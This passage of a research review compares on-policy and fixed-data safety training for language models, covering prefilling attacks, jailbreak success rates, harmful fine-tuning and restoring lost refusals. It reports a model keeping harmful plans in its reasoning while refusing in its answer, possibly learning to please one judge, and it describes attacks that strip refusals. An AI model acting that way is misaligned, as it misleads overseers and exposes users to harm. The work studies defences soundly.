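In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared the rows of the grid on bare prompts. They trained two reasoning models with SFT on STAR-1's prompts and responses, and with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote the responses and a reward model scored them. They also tried SFT on two other datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1, and a preference method called contrastive pivot optimization (CPO) on R2D-R1. The table shows scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions (left), and AIR-Bench, which measures refusals across many kinds of risk (right).

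| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 / 0.26 | 0.73 / 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 / 0.25 | 0.49 / 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.43 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning produced the safest model in every column, but its lead over SFT on STAR-1 was only 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of fixed dataset mattered much more. Changing only the loss could matter as much as switching to on-policy samples. On Qwen3-8B, replacing SFT with CPO on the same R2D-R1 data raised the AIR-Bench score by 0.12, more than reinforcement learning gained over SFT on STAR-1. The advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore come from its training signal rather than its samples.

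Jia and colleagues also found signs that it matters which model wrote the fixed responses. SFT on STAR-1 raised the average AttaQ score of the DeepSeek model by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. They suspect the gap arose because DeepSeek's R1 wrote the STAR-1 responses, and they found that the Granite model gave those responses lower probability. Granite also started out safer, but it ended up with a lower score than the DeepSeek model, so a lack of room to improve can't be the whole explanation.

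Reinforcement learning preserved other abilities better than SFT did. It raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems from 46.3 to 49.5 percent and left its score on a graduate-level science test about the same, while SFT on STAR-1 lowered the science score by 1.7 points. Jia and colleagues ran no prefilling test and no targeted adversarial attacks, so their small safety gains provide little evidence of how either method holds up after a compromised start.

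### Safe answers that follow unsafe reasoning

RECAP rewards only the final answer, so a model can get full reward by continuing a harmful plan in its reasoning and then declining in its answer. Anyone who can read the reasoning could still use the plan. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of mismatch deceptive safety alignment. Their metric measures how often the reasoning and the answer get opposite safety verdicts, not whether the model intends to deceive. They count reasoning as safe if a classifier finds no harm in it, or if the model recognises the harmful intent in at least one sentence and uses that to refuse, stop or redirect. The automated consistency verdicts matched the majority of three human raters on 92 of 100 examples.

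Before any extra training, Google's Gemma4-8B often gave safe answers without safety-aware reasoning. With unsafe reasoning planted in StrongREJECT requests, its final answer was safe 97.4 percent of the time, but its reasoning contained a safety-aware sentence in only 52.1 percent of cases. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B were 98.7 and 97.8 percent.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment (SARA), keeps RECAP's compromised prefixes and changes the reward for harmful prompts to

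$$R=\tfrac12 R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)+\tfrac12 R_{\text{answer}},$$

where a reward model scores the reasoning and the answer from 0 to 1, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number that come before the first safety-aware one. Suppose the reasoning has 20 sentences, recognises the harm in the fifth and scores 0.9, and the answer scores 1. The reward is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.86. If no sentence recognises the harm, $k$ equals $N$ and even a perfectly safe answer earns only 0.5.

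The table shows the results on StrongREJECT with planted reasoning, in percent. Consistency is the share of outputs in which the reasoning and answer got the same verdict.

| Model and training | Safety-aware reasoning | Safe final answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B, SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B, RECAP | 70.9 | 99.0 | 80.5 |
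| DS-Qwen2-14B, SARA | 77.0 | 95.9 | 84.7 |

After RECAP, the eight-billion-parameter model almost always answered safely, but in about 29 percent of cases its reasoning and answer received opposite verdicts. SARA halved that share but made answers slightly less safe. Because the judge that identifies safety-aware sentences also supplied part of SARA's reward, the model might have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Under two other judges, the smaller model showed similar gains over RECAP of 15 and 18 points.

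Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to rewards that depend only on the answer. They support this with the finding that the models' internal activity separates harmful from harmless prompts more clearly just before the answer than at the start of the reasoning. But two of the three models they examined are DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned mainly by imitating R1, so a reward on their own answers can't have directly caused the pattern in those two. A better test changes only the reward. When Zhou and colleagues based the reward only on the overall safety of the reasoning, consistency on the eight-billion-parameter model rose from 70.9 to 84.4 percent, and the safety of its answers did not change.

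The details of the reasoning reward also matter. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only early recognition of harm, 71.6 percent of the reasoning was safety-aware, but the share of safe answers fell to 93.3 percent. A model can evidently learn to note that a request is harmful and still help with it. The compromised prefixes also still helped when used with the new reward. Without them, SARA's share of safe answers in the prefilling test dropped from 97.4 to 92.1 percent on the smaller model and from 95.9 to 90.2 percent on the larger one.

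## Is it the model's own samples that help, or the training signal?

When reinforcement learning beats SFT on safety, the cause could be the use of the model's own text or the training signal. On-policy distillation makes the two easier to separate. The model writes a response, and a teacher model provides its own prediction for each token. Researchers can keep the same teacher and change which model writes the text. Results so far suggest that using the model's own text helps modestly, and that the quality of the teacher's guidance usually matters more.

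### How a teacher scores every token

For safety training, the teacher is often a frozen copy of the same model with an added instruction to refuse harmful requests. The model in training, called the student, never sees that instruction. For a prompt $x$, an instruction $c$, a student $\pi_\theta$ and a teacher $\pi_T$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

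The student generates a response $y$. At each position, the student and the teacher both predict the next token from the same partial response. Some methods swap the two distributions in the KL divergence, which gives the reverse KL.

A teacher gives a full set of probabilities at each token, much like the expert in DAgger, while a preference pair or a reward judges whole responses. The teacher's probabilities are not preference data, because nobody marks one response as better than another.

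This matters most when a model rarely does the right thing. Suppose the student turns back after 5 percent of harmful openings, the teacher does so after 80 percent, and a single logit controls the student's choice. The slope of the loss above is then 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, compared with about 0.21 for the reverse KL and about 0.05 for an expected reward.

Averaged over many samples, the loss for SFT on the teacher's own text equals the formula above with the teacher writing $y$, plus a constant. Comparing the two methods therefore nearly isolates the effect of who writes the text, as long as the instruction, prompts and amount of training stay the same.

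### Fresh text against fixed text

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, introduced a method of this kind called OPSA. Their teacher gets an instruction to refuse when the prompt is harmful and a different one to help fully when it is harmless. They compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, which Lee and colleagues published earlier in 2026. In ThinkSafe, the model answers harmful requests under an instruction to refuse, and a safety classifier removes the unsafe answers. SFT then trains the model on the remaining answers without the instruction, so the model learns from its own text, but that text is fixed.

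Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models with both methods on prompts from the same dataset, SafeChain. Each cell below gives percentages before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA. The reasoning score averages five tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless prompts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
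| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

Four of the five models gave fewer harmful answers after OPSA than after ThinkSafe. Across all five, the average rate of harmful answers was 12.5 percent after OPSA, 17.2 percent after ThinkSafe, and 41.3 percent after SFT on SafeChain's original answers, which a 70-billion-parameter model had written. ThinkSafe therefore achieved most of the improvement over SafeChain without fresh samples, though its training answers were also safer than SafeChain's because of the instruction and the filter.

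The remaining gap of 4.7 points has several possible causes besides fresh text. OPSA's equal mix of the two KL directions probably isn't the reason, because on Qwen3-0.6B a version with only the formula above still beat ThinkSafe on both measures, with 11.8 percent harmful answers and 10.3 percent unnecessary refusals. The instruction is a likelier cause. Fu and colleagues searched for an effective instruction, while their ThinkSafe run was a faithful reproduction and so presumably kept the original.

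ThinkSafe and OPSA also differ in whether the model trains from the middle of an unsafe answer. ThinkSafe's model never does, because the filter removes every unsafe answer. OPSA's students still complied with many harmful requests when training began, so the teacher could correct them partway through their answers without anyone inserting a prefix. On-policy sampling provides this practice only while the model still gives unsafe answers.

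### How much depends on the teacher

To choose an instruction, Fu and colleagues measured the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the instruction changes the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and trained three small models with three of them, using 96 harmful prompts. After training with the weakest instruction (flip rate 11 percent), Qwen3-0.6B still gave harmful answers to 73.0 percent of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. After training with the strongest (flip rate 77.5 percent), it gave harmful answers to 5.1 percent. The instructions ranked in the same order on the other two models.

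All of these runs used fresh samples from the student. A better instruction lowered the harmful rate by 68 points, while the full-size runs of OPSA and ThinkSafe differed by only 3 points on the same model and benchmark. In Fu and colleagues' detailed results, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3 percent of one set of harmless prompts with the weakest instruction and 23.5 percent with the strongest, although they write that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate.

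They also measured where the teacher's predictions differed from the untrained model's, using 500 of that model's responses to harmful prompts. The difference peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. It was largest at words such as "Sure" and "Here" and at formatting that begins a document. After training, OPSA matched the teacher more closely than ThinkSafe did, as expected, because OPSA trains the student to match that teacher. The early peak resembles the one in shallow alignment.

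The teacher's guidance becomes less reliable later in a harmful response. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) let an untrained student begin its answers and had the teacher finish them. The longer the student's opening, the less often the teacher reached a safe ending. The teacher is the same model with an added instruction, so a harmful opening can lead it to continue the harmful answer too. A student trained to match the teacher at that point may learn to do the same.

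EOPSA therefore starts by training on only the first 128 tokens of each response. It allows up to 1,024 once the teacher can recover a safe answer from at least 75 percent of openings that long. It also trains only on tokens where the teacher's top choice signals a change of course or a concern about harm, such as "But" where the student would have carried on. This leaves about 7 tokens per response, compared with 654 for ordinary distillation. On Qwen3-1.7B, these two changes raised the average rate of safe answers from 83.5 to 91.2 percent, with the student writing the text in both cases.

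*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) builds the teacher by adding a refusal direction to the model's internal activity at every token, rather than by giving it an instruction. This teacher refuses nearly everything, including 97 to 100 percent of harmless requests. To keep the student from copying this over-refusal, *SafeSteer* trains it on only 100 harmful prompts and applies the reverse KL to just 50 safety-related tokens in the vocabulary.

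The model's own text was a poor source for choosing those 50 tokens. Li and colleagues normally choose them from the teacher's refusals. When they used the ordinary model's responses instead, the list for Llama 3 8B filled up with line breaks, and the trained model's ASR on JailbreakBench rose from 1 to 75 percent.

### Does on-policy training cost less general ability?

Safety training often makes a model worse at other tasks, which researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. Fu and colleagues argue that SFT adds to this loss by training the model to imitate every token of a fixed response, including tokens unrelated to safety. Distillation has little effect where student and teacher already agree. In their experiment, OPSA scored higher than ThinkSafe on reasoning for all five models, by an average of 3.0 points. The gains were 8.7 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems,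 and 4.5 on science questions, but only 0.9 and 1.5 on two sets of mathematics problems.

Liu and colleagues reran both methods and found almost no difference in reasoning scores. Each cell below shows the average rate of safe answers on the left and the average reasoning score on the right, both in percent.

| Training | Who writes the text | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
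| None | – | 54.4 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 66.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | Another model | 88.3 / 57.3 | 92.8 / 72.6 | 92.0 / 66.3 |
| ThinkSafe | The model, before training | 79.5 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 64.8 |
| GRPO | The current model | 83.7 / 60.0 | 95.1 / 71.9 | 85.4 / 65.7 |
| OPSA | The current model | 88.7 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 65.7 |
| EOPSA | The current model | 91.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 66.7 |

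ThinkSafe kept slightly more reasoning ability than OPSA on both Qwen models and slightly less on the third. GRPO also trains on fresh samples, yet it lowered each Qwen model's score by 2.8 points. EOPSA came closest to preserving the original scores, but it used about a twentieth as much data as OPSA and ThinkSafe, and this lighter training may partly explain why the scores changed so little.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy training with SFT, using the same teacher for both, in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. The teacher reads a plain harmful request, the student reads the same request disguised as role-play, and training pushes the student to respond as if there were no disguise. The on-policy version scores the student's fresh responses, while the SFT version trains on responses the teacher wrote beforehand.

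On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3-8B fell from 57.1 percent to 16.7 after SFT and to 37.9 after on-policy training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 62.6 percent to 3.5 after SFT and to 57.6 after on-policy training. On-policy training lowered Qwen3-8B's score on mathematics problems almost as much as SFT did. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high in these runs, which could account for much of the damage.

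A separate experiment trained models to resist a user's wrong suggestions, using a learning rate for SFT at most twice that for on-policy training. SFT still lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by about 7 at most. This is better evidence that fresh text helps, though the experiment didn't test refusals.

Li and colleagues provide evidence that the loss matters too. SafeSteer changed average general ability by less than a point on each of four models. When they applied its loss to the whole vocabulary and kept everything else the same, Llama 3.2 3B's average on mathematics and coding fell from 44.9 to 41.1 percent.

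Their results for fixed data vary widely. DPO on a mix of helpfulness and safety pairs lowered general ability by 2 to 7 points, and W-DOOR, which had resisted prefilling best in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, lowered it by 15 to 30. But BFPO, a preference method that relies on large amounts of general data, preserved ability about as well as SafeSteer. Moderate evidence therefore suggests that on-policy training tends to reduce general ability less than SFT does, but fresh samples are neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving it.

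### Are the refusals harder to break?

The evidence on this question is weaker, and only Fu and colleagues report a prefilling test. For each of 159 harmful requests, they started the model's reasoning with one agreeable sentence, sampled three responses and judged the final answers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model | Before training | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
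| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6 | 8.2 | 0.4 |

OPSA did better on every model, most clearly on the two distilled ones, but ThinkSafe's fixed text already eliminated 69 to 98 percent of the successful attacks. The test was also mild, because the sentence contained no harmful content and was far shorter than the 200 words of unsafe reasoning in the RECAP tests. The test therefore doesn't show how well OPSA would work after a long harmful opening, where the teacher's guidance is least reliable.

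OPSA's advantage did not extend to every attack. PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising its request, succeeded more often after OPSA than after ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Against a collection of human-written jailbreaks, R1-Distill-8B gave harmful answers 20.9 percent of the time after OPSA and 10.8 percent after ThinkSafe.

Han and colleagues found a larger benefit against an attacker that they trained separately against each model. On 83 harmful requests, it succeeded 16.9 percent of the time against Qwen3-4B after SFT and never after on-policy training. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 12.0 and 1.2 percent. The paper is inconsistent about the attacker's average success rate after SFT. The detailed results average 9.6 percent over three models, while the main text gives 5 percent and the abstract implies 13.

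The third model, gpt-oss-20b, had an ASR of zero after either method. But after SFT, its GPQA score was far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the model may have been too damaged to give a harmful answer. Han and colleagues disguised the request in all of these attacks and never wrote the start of the model's response.

The other two papers add little on this point. Liu and colleagues list three jailbreak attacks (PAIR, GCG and the search method TAP) but no prefilling test. None of the seven safety benchmarks in Li and colleagues' comparison supplies the start of an answer. The four models in that comparison also had an average ASR of about 5 percent or less before training, which left little room to show a difference between fresh and fixed text.

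## Do refusals learned on-policy survive harmful fine-tuning?

No published study appears to have trained the same model on offline and on-policy preference data and then fine-tuned both versions on the same harmful data. The closest experiment used distillation instead of preference pairs, then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems. Afterward, a model that had learned safety from its own text gave harmful answers to 5.2 percent of test requests on average, compared with 15.5 percent for a model that had learned it from its teacher's text. But when a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the on-policy model did no better than one with ordinary safety training.

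"On-policy" could describe the original safety training, the later fine-tuning or an attempt to repair the damage, and the evidence for each is separate. The original developer chooses how a chat model learns to refuse, but after release, a company that adapts the model chooses how to train it further. Repair starts from a model that has already lost some of its refusals.

### Why resistance to prefilling may not carry over

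Fine-tuning can change the weights that cause a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, whereas a prefilling test changes no weights. A model that passes a prefilling test could therefore still give harmful answers after fine-tuning.

Suppose two models both open with a refusal 99 percent of the time. After a harmful opening, the model with recovery training switches to refusing 90 percent of the time, while the other does so 5 percent of the time. In each model, one logit controls the opening and another controls the switch. Fine-tuning then lowers either the opening logit alone or both logits by 5. The table shows how often each model answers an ordinary harmful request.

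| Model | Before fine-tuning | Only the opening changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns back 5 percent of the time | 0.95% | 57% | 60% |
| Turns back 90 percent of the time | 0.1% | 6% | 57% |

Recovery training helps a lot if later training damages only the openings of responses, and hardly at all if it also damages the recovery behaviour. Qi and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning changes the first tokens most, which favours the first case. Their recovery-trained Llama 2 model lost less safety than the original when the later data was harmless. Harmful data still broke its refusals, although in several cases it ended with a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the original.

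Bach and colleagues measured both kinds of resistance in four chat models. Their earlier method penalised tokens that the base model favoured, and applied the penalty while the aligned model was writing. Here they built a similar penalty into the weights, using 330 fixed pairs of harmful requests and answers. To test fine-tuning, they trained each model on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and then gave it harmful requests from AdvBench. They call their measure a "harmfulness rejection rate" but mark lower values as better, so it evidently counts harmful answers. All figures are percentages.

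| Model | Prefilled ASR, original | Prefilled ASR, with penalty | Harmful after fine-tuning, original | Harmful after fine-tuning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9 | 44.3 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 4.7 |

Among the original models, Qwen3 was the easiest to prefill but gave the fewest harmful answers after fine-tuning. Llama 2 resisted prefilling far better but gave twice as many harmful answers as Qwen3 after fine-tuning. Resistance to prefilling is therefore a poor guide to resistance to fine-tuning when comparing different models. Within each model, however, the penalty improved both results. Qi and colleagues' recovery training also lowered Llama 2's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning to 4.4 percent. Both methods use fixed data, so a model doesn't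 need on-policy training to keep most of its refusals through mild, harmless fine-tuning.

Whoever runs the later training can also protect the opening tokens directly. A constrained loss from 2024 multiplies the usual SFT gradient for token $t$ by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\beta_t$ is large for the first five tokens and small afterwards. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. If a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 when $\beta_t$ is 2 and 0.89 when $\beta_t$ is 0.1. The model can therefore keep learning the body of an answer while its opening stays nearly fixed.

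Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama 2's chat model from 1.5 to 88.9 percent, while the constrained loss held it to 4.6 percent. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could apply such a loss to its customers' training runs. This would not protect a model with open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can choose a different loss.

### Does safety last longer when the model learns from its own text?

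Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, started with a model trained on safety examples throughout pretraining, the stage in which a model learns language from a very large body of text. Safety learned this way lasted well, but the model was poor at other tasks, so they used it as a teacher for SmolLM2-1.7B, a standard model of the same size. SmolLM2 wrote the training text in the on-policy version, and the teacher wrote it in the off-policy version.

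They also tried an on-policy version with a different teacher, which had learned safety only after pretraining. All the models received the same ordinary safety training and then one pass over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows, as percentages, the average ASR on four sets of harmful requests and the average accuracy on four general benchmarks, measured before the mathematics training.

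| Safety training | Who writes the distillation text | ASR before | ASR after | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety during pretraining (the teacher's own line) | – | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary safety training only | – | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| Distillation from an ordinary safe teacher | The student | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |
| Distillation from the safety-pretrained teacher | The teacher | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
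| Distillation from the safety-pretrained teacher | The student | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |

The students in the last two rows looked equally safe before the mathematics training, and only the later test showed a difference. The on-policy student also had the lower ASR on each of the four sets of requests. The student in the third row also learned from its own text, but its safety lasted no better than with ordinary training. In this experiment, the benefit required both the student's own text and the unusual teacher.

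The quality of the teacher's signal also mattered when Shang and colleagues moved to Llama 3.2 3B, which splits text into tokens differently from the teacher. They tried two on-policy methods. With the one that carefully matched the two sets of tokens, the student's ASR after training on mathematics was 11.6 percent. With the cruder one, which paired tokens by position, it was 23.6 percent, worse than the 18.7 percent after ordinary safety training.

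The comparison between the student's text and the teacher's text has two weaknesses. The on-policy version used the reverse KL divergence and the off-policy version used the forward one, so they differed in loss as well as in which model wrote the text. The student also started as a base model with no safety training, so its text could drift into harmful passages that the teacher could correct but would seldom write itself.

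Shang and colleagues found some support for this second explanation. In places where the untrained student had written harmful words, on-policy distillation reduced the probability of those words far more than off-policy distillation did. The advantage may therefore come from training on harmful passages, which fixed text could also include. A chat model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests would write fewer such passages and might benefit less from on-policy distillation.

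Shang and colleagues also tested harmful fine-tuning by replacing part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers. With 10 percent harmful data, the on-policy student had an ASR of 51.0 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for the model given ordinary safety training. From 20 percent upwards, the two were about equal. The student's teacher, the safety-pretrained model, had an ASR of only 23.2 percent at 20 percent harmful data, so the student had gained only part of its resistance. Shang and colleagues report no off-policy student in this test, so the results can't show whether learning from its own text made the student more resistant to harmful data.

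### Preference pairs and the wording of refusals

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO on fixed pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO on pairs the model generated itself. To make the self-generated pairs, the model wrote 50 responses to each prompt before training. One scoring model rated their helpfulness and another their harmfulness, and a selection rule paired a safe, helpful response with a worse one. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench before and after that fine-tuning.

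| Model | Dataset pairs, before / after | Self-generated pairs, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.1 / 75.4 | 0.2 / 71.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 66.3 / 86.8 | 58.1 / 84.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.6 / 48.5 | 3.5 / 45.8 |

After fine-tuning, the models trained on self-generated pairs had harmful rates 2 to 4 points lower than the other models. For Alpaca and Vicuna, however, the rate rose more with self-generated pairs because it had started lower. Self-generated pairs made these two models safer before and after fine-tuning, but did not make their safety more durable. The differences are also small compared with the overall increase in harmful answers. With either kind of pair, Mistral went from almost no harmful answers to more than 70 percent after fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

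The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses either. An Alpaca 7B model wrote the responses in the dataset's pairs, so for Alpaca both sets of pairs came from nearly the same source. The self-generated recipe still did better on Alpaca, which suggests that the selection rule caused at least part of the gain.

A second experiment on Alpaca supports this. Zhang and colleagues used the same pool of self-generated responses and changed only how they chose the preferred one. After later fine-tuning, the harmful rate was 58.6 percent when they chose the safe responses most probable under the model, and 65.8 percent when they chose the least probable. This 7-point gap is wider than any that remained after later fine-tuning in the table above. Closeness to what the model would normally write may therefore help safety last, but sampling from the model doesn't guarantee it,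 since all of these responses were the model's own.

Self-generated pairs also leave some prompts out of the training data. For 34 percent of the prompts, none of Alpaca's 50 responses was safe enough to use. Zhang and colleagues suggest drawing more samples or adding checked responses from other sources.

Changing the wording of fixed refusals had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal is an outlier in the model's behaviour because the model gives nearly the same sentence in response to very different requests. When they trained a model to answer every harmful request with the same refusal, it learned the sentence within about 100 steps, as fast as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. At the start of training, the gradient from the refusal was also about eight times as large as the gradient from responses written for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest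 that later updates can overwrite such a refusal as easily as the model learned it.

They then used SFT to train three base models on 1,000 harmful requests mixed with 9,000 harmless ones. The answers to the harmful requests were either stock refusals or explanations of why the request was harmful, written by a related chat model. After training on 10,000 more harmless examples, the models had the following harmful rates.

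| Model | Stock refusals | Explanations | Explanations with recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 | 58.7 | 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.5 | 70.1 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.8 | 60.6 | 79.5 |

Explanations lowered the final rate by 16 to 19 points, even though another model wrote them and they stayed the same throughout training. They were much longer than stock refusals, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of length, content and probability.

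The last column conflicts with Bach and colleagues' result for recovery training on Llama 2, perhaps because the starting models differed. Llama 2's chat model already refused well, while these base models had to learn refusals and recovery together. On Llama 3, the version with recovery training already gave harmful responses 63.8 percent of the time before the later fine-tuning, so it had little safety to preserve.

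### Does the method of later training matter?

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of later training, including SFT, DPO, ORPO and SFT with a KL penalty, on tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They kept the starting models and data the same across methods, then tested the trained models with five kinds of jailbreak prompt.

With little training, the methods produced similar attack success rates (ASRs). With more, Vennemeyer and colleagues report that SFT and DPO made models vulnerable fastest, while ORPO and the KL penalty slowed the change. After the longest mathematics training, the ORPO model had an ASR of 8.7 percent and solved 60.0 percent of the problems, while the model trained with inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3 percent and solved 73.5 percent. In inoculation prompting, some training prompts explicitly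 ask for bad behaviour so that the model ties such behaviour to the request.

The results are less clear when averaged over all amounts of training. On mathematics, SFT had an average ASR of 8.5 percent, the second lowest of the six methods, and the KL penalty had the highest at 11.5 percent. On the other three tasks, the methods' averages were within about 1.6 percentage points of one another. The finding against SFT and DPO therefore depends on the largest training runs. ORPO and DPO also received unsafe responses as rejected examples, so their later data contained a safety signal that SFT lacked.

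None of the six methods is on-policy, and there is reason to expect on-policy reinforcement learning to disturb a model less. Suppose a model already solves 60 percent of a set of mathematics problems. It could reach a perfect score by dropping its wrong solutions and keeping the correct ones in their current proportions. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. Now suppose the model must instead learn to always write one fixed solution of 100 tokens, and it currently gives each token a probability of 0.6. The divergence would then be −100 ln 0.6, or about 51.

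Real training may not reach either policy, but the example shows why rewarding a model's own correct answers can require a much smaller change than training it to imitate someone else's. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that on-policy training usually reduced general ability less than SFT did. But that finding is about abilities, and a small change on mathematics problems doesn't ensure a small change on harmful requests. Vennemeyer and colleagues' KL penalty has the same limitation, because it measures the change only on the prompts used for the task.

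Vennemeyer and colleagues started from released chat models and did not vary how those models had learned to refuse, so even a clear advantage for on-policy training at the later stage would not show whether refusals first learned on-policy hold up better. An attacker would also have no reason to choose a fine-tuning method that does less damage to refusals.

### Restoring lost refusals

Developers can try to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened, a process called realignment. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four SFT methods and two preference methods on four chat models. DPO restored safety best but made the models less useful. Earlier rounds of damage and repair also had lasting effects, so a repaired model may not behave like one that was never tampered with.

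Bach and colleagues applied their penalty to models that fine-tuning on Dolly had already weakened. Harmful answers fell from 25.5 to 1.0 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 24.7 to 0.5 percent on Qwen2.5 7B, and math accuracy rose on both. But in a prefilling test after the repair, attacks still succeeded 44.5 percent of the time, close to the 47.4 percent they report for a model before the damage. With the other methods they tried, attacks succeeded 69 to 73 percent of the time. The repair therefore restored the model's original shallow refusals, which appear almost perfect on ordinary requests but often fail under prefilling.

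Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, tried to restore a fine-tuned model's refusals without losing the skill it had learned. They trained a student to match the predictions of two frozen teachers, the original chat model on harmful requests and the fine-tuned model on task examples. Despite the title, the algorithm printed in the paper trains on stored examples and never samples from the student.

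Fine-tuning on a mix of database queries and harmful answers raised the attack success rate (ASR) of three models to between 60 and 65 percent. After repair in each model's normal chat format, the ASR fell to about 2 percent for Llama 2, 7 to 11 percent for Qwen2.5 and 5 to 6 percent for Gemma 2, close to the levels before the fine-tuning. The models kept nearly all of their skill with database queries. When Guo and colleagues left out the second teacher in a test on Llama 2, the score on queries fell from 0.607 to 0.563, while the ASR changed by only 3 points.

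On-policy preference training might work better for repairing a damaged model than for training one that already refuses well. If a damaged model complies with 62 percent of harmful requests, and is equally likely to comply with each one, eight samples per prompt will include both a refusal and a harmful answer about 98 percent of the time, so a judge would have a useful pair for nearly every prompt. A model that complied almost every time would probably still need examples from a fixed dataset first. Neither Bach and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tried this kind of repair.

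### How small changes in the test can reverse a result

The format of the test prompt can affect whether a repair appears to work. Guo and colleagues repaired Llama 2 in its normal chat format and then tested it in a minimal one. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 2.4 percent in the normal format and 19.7 percent in the minimal one, which they treat as a sign that the repair depends on the prompt. But the model already had an ASR of 18.6 percent in the minimal format before it was attacked, so most of the apparent failure was a weakness it already had.

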